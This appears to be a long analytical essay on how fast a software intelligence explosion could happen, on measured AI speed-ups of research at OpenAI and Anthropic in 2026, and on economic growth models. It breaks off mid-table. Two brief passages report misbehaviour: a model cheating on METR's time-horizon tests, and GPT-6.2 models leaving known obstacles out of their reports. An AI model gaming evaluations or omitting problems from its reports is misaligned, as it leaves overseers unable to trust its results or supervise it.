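Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how much progress such a burst would bring. Its model starts when AI has fully automated AI research and keeps compute fixed. The result depends mainly on three numbers:

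- the first speed-up in software progress
- the returns to research effort, *r*
- the distance to the limits of software efficiency.

For the first speed-up, Forethought uses its median of 8 and range of 2 to 32. It set the median below most of the estimates it collected, which were between 10 and 28, because less capable AI systems will have made some of the easy improvements by then.

The estimate of *r* starts from data on computer vision and goes through five adjustments.

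| Step | Estimate of *r* |
| --- | --- |
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the gain in ability from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Allow for no new, larger scale of hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Allow for improvements made before full automation | 1.2 |

Forethought then uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central figure is sensitive to the adjustment in the second row, which doubles *r* as a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead, with no other changes, lowers the final estimate to about 1.0, which is the threshold.

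Forethought ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. The middle column below gives the share of simulations in which a given amount of AI progress happened within a year or within four months. Progress is measured at recent rates, including the contribution of new chips. For comparison, the last column gives the share of the assumed range of first speed-ups that would be enough if the pace then stayed constant.

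| Progress | Forethought's simulations | Constant first speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Forethought's one-year results, which it rounds to 60 and 20 per cent, are almost the same as the figures with no feedback. Over a year, the feedback loop speeds up some simulations and slows down others, and the two effects roughly cancel. Software accounts for about half of recent progress, so making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and 60 per cent of the assumed range for the initial speed-up is at least that high. Any doubt about the eightfold initial speed-up therefore applies to the 60 per cent figure too, whatever one thinks of *r*. The feedback loop does make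 a real difference to the chance of a very intense burst lasting a few months.

The results barely change when Forethought includes retraining, but they change more if AI takes over research gradually. That version starts further from the limits and with a higher *r*, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent.

### What ends the burst?

In Forethought's model, *r* falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles, and reaches zero when software can't get any better. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. The median distance to the limit is 11 years' worth of progress, so *r* would drop below 1 after less than two years' worth. At the median speed, progress would accelerate for about five months, then continue more and more slowly.

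To estimate how far away the limits are, Forethought compares AI with the human brain. It assumes that training the first system to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. If so, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought widens this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

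It then estimates how much better than the brain a learning system could be. The brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. AI developers usually train a model on far more data relative to its size, and Forethought guesses that a better balance between size and data would make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplying these by four more guesses gives a total between 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought lowers the upper end to 10^10 because it may have counted some gains twice.

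Together, the two steps leave room for software to become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so that gain equals 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

Forethought calls this estimate a massive uncertainty, and even the low end is far beyond any gain on record. The largest gain it found was a reduction of about 100-fold in the compute needed to match GPT-2. That comparison is a little unfair, since Forethought is estimating how much more a fixed amount of training could achieve, while the GPT-2 figure measures how much less compute developers need to reach an old level of performance. There doesn't seem to be a better method, though. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* also caps algorithmic progress, and its default range came from an internal poll.

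*r* might instead stay high until software is close to its limits, or fall sharply early on because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments. Ord adds that an explosion could stop well below the best possible intelligence, because neural networks or silicon chips have their own limits. Two explosions that started from different designs might end at different levels.

### Would a finite burst be enough?

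A burst doesn't have to last long to take AI from human level to superintelligence. Forethought very roughly estimates that the "superintelligent AI researcher" in *AI 2027* is about six years of progress, at the recent pace, beyond full automation. Six years is also the low end of its range for how far progress could go before reaching its limits. An eightfold speed-up in software would make overall progress four times as fast as it has been recently, and if that pace stayed constant, six years of progress would take 18 months. With Forethought's other median values it would take longer, because progress would slow well before the end. In *AI 2027* it takes eight months, and Forethought puts the chance of something faster than that scenario at about 20 per cent.

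An AI that is superintelligent at research might not be superintelligent in other fields, where it may lack useful feedback. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would solve this problem for today's kinds of AI.

How far a burst goes depends on more than whether *r* is above 1. AI could still reach superintelligence quickly with an *r* of 0.9 if the first speed-up were large and the limits were distant, and it could fall short with an *r* of 2 if training runs stopped getting shorter or useful feedback ran out. AI companies can measure some of these factors as they go, and Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, but they can't measure how far software is from its limits until progress starts to slow.

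## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing measurements of how AI had changed their own research. Most of these figures measure how much researchers use AI or how many tasks it completes. Only a few measure whether the companies' models are improving faster, and those show the least dramatic changes.

### How much do researchers use AI?

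Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By October 2026, several leading companies had reported that AI wrote most of their new code, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

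If AI writes 80 per cent of the code, research speeds up by much less than five times, because researchers spend only part of their time writing code. Suppose that part used to be 30 per cent. If AI writes four-fifths of the code instantly, researchers save 24 per cent of their time, and their research goes about 1.3 times as fast. They also have to spend some of the saved time checking what the AI wrote. And when AI's contribution is measured as a share of code, a throwaway script counts as much as a new training method of equal length.

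OpenAI also measures how long its coding agents work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents worked fewer hours in total than the company's research staff until June 2026. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. By October, according to a second report published under the same title on 18 November, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, or about eight per day of a five-day week.

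The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Over 250 working days, that would equal a $600,000 salary. But neither the hours nor the dollar value measures how much useful work the agents did, since an agent that spends all night on a bug and fails to fix it adds to both.

A staff survey comes closer to measuring the value of coding agents. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their access to the leading agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its compute, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

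If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Some of that extra labour would duplicate other work, so research would go about 1.3 times as fast, assuming a parallel penalty of 0.5. On the same figures, eight agent workdays are worth about two-thirds of one researcher's day, so an agent does about a twelfth as much in a day as a researcher.

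This is a crude calculation from people's guesses about a hypothetical trade. They may find it easier to imagine losing a tool than losing colleagues, or the reverse. But the calculation gives a much smaller gain than the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported, and it suggests that useful research has grown much less than agent hours.

Some of the benefits are easier to see in how people work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, but the company had much more compute by then, so the agents don't account for all of the increase.

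### How much of the work can AI complete?

In a November report, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

These averages conceal large differences between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
| --- | --- |
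| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training or testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run trained models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives agents' success rates for broader categories of task from August to October. Agents succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks and 58 per cent of analysis tasks, but only 43 per cent of infrastructure-building tasks.

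According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier does most of the rating. It reads records of what researchers asked agents to do, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain. This probably makes the remaining ratings more reliable, but it could remove a lot of the work that is hardest to judge, such as deciding whether a research direction is promising.

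The mix of tasks is a bigger problem. Researchers choose what to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and inference code, agents would succeed 52 per cent of the time. If monitoring rose to four-fifths of requests, the rate would be 68 per cent, even though the agents had not improved. Monitoring and technical help were in fact among the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers also started to delegate longer and more complex tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

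Anthropic's index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result would be inflated if Claude tends to overrate AI work.

An index like this can rise suddenly even if AI improves smoothly. If Claude went from doing 80 per cent of many projects to doing 90 per cent, and the raters' threshold for "leading" a project lay in between, all of those projects would enter the index at once. The index also doesn't measure speed directly. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because the work it does lead still takes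 time to run and supervise.

### Does a completed task save time?

An agent that succeeds half the time isn't necessarily useful, because someone has to check its work. Suppose that briefing the agent and checking its work takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and that the person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails. The agent would then speed up two-to-four-hour tasks by only 3 per cent at March's success rate of 23 per cent, but by 35 per cent at October's rate of 46 per cent. Doubling the success rate could therefore turn an almost useless agent into a useful one. If briefing and checking took half as long as the task, the agent would still slow people down slightly at October's rate.

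METR tested this kind of trade-off in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

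This trial is the best reason to be wary of the productivity gains that AI companies' staff report. It isn't good evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are far better than the tools it tested. The developers were also experts in their own code, so AI could help them less than it might help someone working on an unfamiliar system.

METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. Many developers were withholding tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones on which AI helped most. METR therefore thought the true gain was likely to be larger and decided to redesign the experiment. As agents become more useful, fewer developers are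 willing to work without them, which undermines the most reliable way to measure the speed-up.

### Can AI do the research as well as the engineering?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a harder task, investigating research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

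Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be unusually strict when judging someone else's attempt at their own paper. But the result matches complaints from OpenAI's researchers that their agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before running it at a larger scale. High-level planning also accounted for only a tiny part of what agents wrote in OpenAI's September data.

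OpenAI's account of how it developed its models shows the same division between doing and deciding. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its September model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, its November model, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers who work on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

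Two anecdotes about pretraining are weak evidence, but they describe a kind of help that counts of tasks and lines of code wouldn't measure. A single good suggestion about pretraining could matter more than thousands of monitored runs. One of the researchers also told OpenAI that they had no confidence people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Claims that AI has done research on its own need careful reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol found a training configuration, chose the chips and ran the training script after a short prompt, but an OpenAI employee later qualified the claim.

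Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR tried to measure Sol's before the model's release, it found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted the same attempts as successes. METR didn't consider any of its estimates robust, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

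If testers can't easily agree on what counts as success in a controlled test, success rates from everyday work are somewhat doubtful too. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Such omissions make an agent harder to supervise, even if it completes more tasks.

### What does OpenAI's "High" rating mean?

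OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under that framework, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to the public. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High, and neither did any of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July.

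In the 2025 version of the framework, AI reaches the High threshold when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher, working as they did in 2024, a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or several months of progress at about five times the 2024 pace.

High therefore describes assistance to researchers, which is fairly modest compared with an intelligence explosion. Even if each assistant were as productive as the researcher they helped, research labour would only double. At λ = 0.5, that would raise the pace of research by about 40 per cent.

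OpenAI used five tests to assess the models, which Mowshowitz lists:

- find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs
- write a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improve a trained model at a given task, with limited time and compute
- build machine-learning models for data competitions, and compare them with reference solutions.

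The tests cover a good range of engineering, and a computer can score most of them. None requires a model to decide which research is worth doing. Mowshowitz was struck by the size of the jump on the third test, which he took as a sign of how quickly AI goes from little help to very helpful once it is good enough. He considers the tests insufficient on their own but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

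OpenAI has some evidence of that kind. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The question closely follows the wording of the threshold, but the poll was small and only measured preference. A researcher might prefer the model because it is available at any hour and never needs managing, even if they don't get twice as much done with it.

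### Is progress itself any faster?

If AI were greatly speeding up research, models should be improving faster, unless something else was slowing them down. Anthropic looked for such an acceleration in September 2026 and found no sustained doubling in the pace of improvement. A smaller speedup, such as 1.5 times the old pace, would be consistent with that finding.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen steadily. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian report.

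A steady slope on this index means that progress isn't accelerating much, but progress can still be fast. If 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then 14 points a year correspond to about a ninefold annual gain in effective compute.

We can also use the slopes to make a rough estimate of the speed-up. If software and new chips each contribute about half of the 14 points a year, doubling the pace of software progress would raise the total to 21. A rise to 16.4, with chips contributing the same amount, would mean software was improving about 1.3 times as fast as before. OpenAI's staff survey gave the same figure, but this may be a coincidence. The two slopes come from different versions of the index, and OpenAI's covers little more than a year of one company's models.

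The index could miss a real acceleration for several reasons. A new model depends on research from months earlier, so the agents of October 2026 can hardly have affected the models of that autumn. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks during the summer and restricted its most advanced model after that. And the index measures how capable the best models are, regardless of what they cost to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, beats it on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI chose that test, but if gains like this are common, they would let a company run many more AI researchers on the same budget.

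A single company's trend can also mislead in the other direction. Mowshowitz suggests that a change in Anthropic's trend on the index may partly reflect the company catching up with OpenAI and shifting its focus. Epoch AI's version of the index gives Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost the same score.

### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the steady slope is important. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to stay very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that each further gain takes more resources than the last. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to keep progress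 at its present pace.

A simple model shows how much the strength of the feedback matters. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in AI software leads to another *k* per cent by making research more productive. That improvement leads to a further *k*² per cent, and so on, so the total is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

If the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and progress is only 11 to 25 per cent faster than without the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a gain of about 9 per cent per index point against a threshold of 15 per cent, give a *k* of 0.6. Progress would then be 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback, and strengthening the feedback by about two-thirds would make it self-sustaining.

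The steady index fits Naam's lower range better. If the feedback had grown from almost nothing to 0.6 since early 2025, we would expect a visible acceleration by now, unless the problems had become much harder or the effects were slow to appear. METR's first trial also casts doubt on the engineers' fourfold estimate behind the 0.6.

Naam's conclusion about the future is less well supported than his account of the present. He wrote in September, before OpenAI reported that agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March. That rise may partly reflect a change in the mix of tasks, but it weakens the claim that AI is making little progress on real research. The calculation about checking also shows that an agent's usefulness can rise much faster than its success rate, so the feedback may already be stronger than he estimated.

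Naam admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and asks for better data. Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay in his newsletter, is agnostic. He thinks Naam's case rests on many assumptions and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly that the systems of 2040 will look godlike either way. Smith's answer is reasonable for someone planning decades ahead but less useful to a government that needs to know whether it will have two years or fifteen to respond.

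### What the companies haven't published

Sarma and colleagues found that no leading AI company systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. They also found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

OpenAI's November report fills part of this gap with success rates and researchers' accounts of who had which ideas. But the company chose the measures, supplied the data and used AI to rate much of it. Outsiders can't check whether an experienced researcher would agree with the AI's ratings, or whether the omitted tasks would have lowered the score.

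A company could learn much more by randomly giving some teams the newest agents a few months before others, then comparing how much each team's work improved the next model. The teams without the new agents would probably object, as METR's developers did. OpenAI had an unplanned chance to study something similar in August, when new security rules restricted work on its most advanced model. Within a week, compute for that model's group in the affected training work had fallen by 59 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the lost compute had gone to other models. OpenAI did not publish how much the restrictions slowed the research.

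## How far could abundant intelligence speed up science and the economy?

Suppose that human-level AI costs very little to run and already does every job it can do well, so that the speed of adoption no longer matters. Science and industry would still need laboratories, machines, land and energy, and people for some of the work. Economists' estimates for this case range from a one-off gain of about a fifth to growth that explodes within six years. Much of the disagreement is about how much the need for those other inputs would limit what AI could do.

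### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that we each have 100 million times more transistors on a desktop computer than people had in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, the kind of task Jones calls a weak link. If production needs many different tasks, and more of one can't make up for too little of another, the scarcest tasks limit total output.

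In the simplest version, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task that get done:

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ *x*)

Here *x* is the amount of a given task, and every *x* starts at 1. If AI makes half of the tasks infinitely productive, 1 ÷ *x* falls to zero for those tasks. The average of 1 ÷ *x* across all tasks drops from 1 to 0.5, so output only doubles. If AI does the same for 90 per cent of the tasks, the average drops to 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

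Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the general formula:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP currently spent on the tasks AI takes over, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The harmonic mean is the case where σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ.

| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
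| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1% higher | 2% higher | 6% higher |
| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

The second row gives Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate for AI that does all cognitive work. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive tasks. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy about 19 per cent richer, which is less than ten years of ordinary growth.

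That figure holds only if nothing else changes. If AI did all the accounting, though, some accountants would retrain as nurses or electricians, so more people would do the work that AI can't. In the harmonic-mean example, suppose everyone whose task AI takes over moves to the remaining half of the tasks and does them as well as the people already there. The amount of that work doubles, so output rises fourfold instead of twofold. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, it rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. The same change would raise the 19 per cent gain to 78 per cent. Few accountants would be as good at electrical work as existing electricians, so the true figure probably lies between the lower and higher estimates, and closer to the higher one after people have had time to retrain.

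The value of σ matters even more, as the table shows. Low spending on computing is one reason to think σ is below 1. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as its price collapsed. But in a talk in May 2026, Jones showed that information technology's share of US output has stayed below 5 per cent since the 1980s. This is reasonable evidence about computers that needed people to tell them what to do, but weaker evidence about AI that can decide for itself what to compute.

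### Why the last tasks matter most

In the harmonic-mean example, automating the first 90 per cent of tasks multiplies output by ten. Automating the next 9 per cent multiplies it by ten again, and automating the last 1 per cent removes the limit. Whether any essential tasks still need people therefore matters far more than how good AI is at the rest.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if 5 per cent of tasks always need people and σ is 0.3, automating the rest eventually makes output 3.6 times as high. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year, well below today's 2 per cent. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, either outcome is possible.

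Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. Some of these tasks could limit GDP growth without slowing science. People may always want to watch humans play football, and a shortage of footballers would hold down measured growth because people would spend more and more of their income on the few things that stayed scarce, but it wouldn't delay experiments. A shortage of electricians, however, could delay new laboratories and factories until robots are good enough to do the wiring.

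Jones and Tonetti also simulate the path to these outcomes. In their model, automation produces new ideas, and the ideas make more automation possible. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In his talk, Jones gave a newer version of the fast case, in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

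The historical data behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that gap would fall to 0.1 points, which would remove most of the reason for growth to speed up.

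The simulations also base the speed of automation on the past. A system that could do all cognitive work would break that pattern, however the past is measured. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because the blogger expects automation sooner than Jones does. Once human-level AI is in full use, the formula for the gain is a better guide than the simulated dates.

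### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known estimate for science comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

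Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up, and not more, because he thinks other factors will limit what intelligence can do. Cells and animals can grow only so fast, and many experiments have to follow one another. Some fields lack data. In particle physics, for example, clever theorists have many theories but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict, and nobody can break the laws of physics. Regulation, habit and people's reluctance to take part in trials also slow progress. He thinks these limits would badly slow AI at first, but that it would find ways around many of them over time.

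He expects as much as a tenfold gain because he thinks a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that people could have made many of them much earlier. Scientists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. More researchers of the right kind might have realised this sooner. This is a good reason to expect faster discovery, but a weaker reason to expect discoveries to become treatments faster, because clinical trials take up much of the time in between.

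Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. Better drugs would need much smaller trials, which doctors could organise and fill much faster. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. A trial needs about 390 patients in each group to show reliably that a drug raises this to 60 per cent, but only about 20 to show that a drug raises it to 90 per cent.

Smaller trials don't help when the outcome takes years to appear. A drug given at 60 to prevent dementia at 80 needs a 20-year trial, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts who will become ill. They need long-term data to show that the sign is reliable, though older studies may already provide some. Tenfold progress therefore seems more plausible for infections and many cancers than for ageing.

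In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei wrote that sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year might be possible. His 2024 essay had mentioned 20 per cent only as a dream scenario for developing countries, which can catch up by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's arithmetic

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows about 25-fold a year because of more chips and better software. They describe this as more than 500 times faster. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would rise sharply.

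The figure of 500 overstates the difference because it compares annual percentage growth. AI's work, growing 25-fold a year, doubles about every 2.6 months, while human research, growing 4 per cent a year, doubles about every 18 years. Measured in doublings, AI's work therefore grows about 80 times faster. The comparison also counts improvements in AI's chips and software but not in human researchers' tools. Neither correction weakens the argument much, since even at 80 times the growth rate, AI's work would soon far exceed human effort.

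Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion apply here too, including that ideas get harder to find. The Bloom study he cites also found that research productivity across the US economy has halved about every 13 years. At that rate, a century of progress would make ideas about 200 times harder to find. Making that much progress in a decade would also mean going ten times faster, which takes 100 times the effort if the parallel penalty λ is 0.5. By the end of the decade, the world would need about 20,000 times today's research effort.

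If AI's work grows 25-fold a year, it will grow 20,000-fold in just over three years. If λ is only 0.3, the world would need about 430,000 times today's effort, which would take four years at that rate. Even if software stopped improving and the supply of chips kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, AI's work would grow 20,000-fold in a little over eight years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth in computing, and after a few years this could matter a lot. But if the growth lasts, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas wouldn't by itself prevent a century of progress in a decade.

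Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is much more damaging. MacAskill and Moorhouse count the amount of thinking done, but much of science and engineering is building things and waiting to see what happens. As in AI research, speeding up a project tenfold requires cutting the waiting to no more than a tenth of the time the whole project now takes. That seems realistic for mathematics, software and perhaps much of chemistry, if simulations become good enough. It seems less realistic for fusion reactors or new crops, unless researchers can run far more tests side by side and skip most of the failures. They would need many more laboratories and much more equipment, so the pace of science would depend on how quickly the economy could build them.

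### Robots that build robots

AI and robots that could do all physical work would end the shortage of workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economic models of this case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that fully automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth, and they consider this result robust. Today an extra machine usually needs someone to run it, so each added machine helps less than the last. If robots also run the machines, twice as many machines can produce twice as much.

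A simple example shows how much faster growth could be. Suppose that $2.50 worth of machines and buildings produces $1 of output a year without any human labour, and that 5 per cent of the stock wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti use similar figures for today's economy. If owners reinvest a fifth of output, as they do now, the stock grows by:

0.20 ÷ 2.50 − 0.05 = 3% a year

So full automation alone needn't make the economy grow faster. Growth speeds up sharply if owners reinvest more or if the machines get cheaper. With three-fifths of output reinvested, the stock of machines grows by 19 per cent a year and doubles in about four years. If the machines also cost half as much to build, the stock grows by 43 per cent a year and doubles in about two.

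Both changes are plausible. Owners have a strong reason to reinvest when machines soon earn back their cost, and robots should get much cheaper when other robots make them. But if governments taxed the gains heavily and people spent most of the money, the economy would grow more slowly, and people might reasonably prefer that.

Raw materials are another possible limit. Forethought accepts that scarce resources may take more and more work to extract, but notes that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. Energy is a more distant limit, and a boom could transform the world long before reaching it. Forethought roughly estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billion-fold if people could capture everything the Sun emits. A 100,000-fold increase is about 17 doublings, which would take about 33 years if each took two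 years.

### When feedback loops combine

An intelligence explosion could stall inside an AI company and still happen in the economy as a whole. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips let companies run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

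A stripped-down version with two loops shows how they add up. Suppose the returns to software research, *r*, are 0.9, so software progress would slow down on its own. Hardware research has historically had a much higher return, of about 5. If AI does only 5 per cent of hardware research, each doubling of AI's work adds only a twentieth of a doubling to that research, so the hardware loop contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The total is then:

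0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15

This total is above 1, so progress accelerates, even though people still do nearly all of the hardware research. If the return on hardware research were below 2 instead of 5, the total would fall below 1. The return could be that low, because the figure of 5 includes the contribution of equipment as well as researchers.

Davidson and colleagues find something similar in a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. If AI fully automates software research and does just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. No real economy could do that, so the result is more useful as a prediction that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model limited it. New chip factories take years to build, so there would be time for only a few rounds of construction in those six years.

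Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would probably agree, since growth in their model explodes once the weak links are gone. Both models include feedback and bottlenecks, so the main question is how quickly machines would take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their answer on decades of data from American industry, during which no machine could do a researcher's job. Evidence from robots learning unfamiliar physical work would be more relevant, because physical tasks are the ones human-level AI would leave unfinished.

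### How fast is that?

The table converts each estimated growth rate into the time output or income would take to double if that rate stayed constant. The estimates are only roughly comparable because they cover different economies and dates.

| Case | Growth a year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
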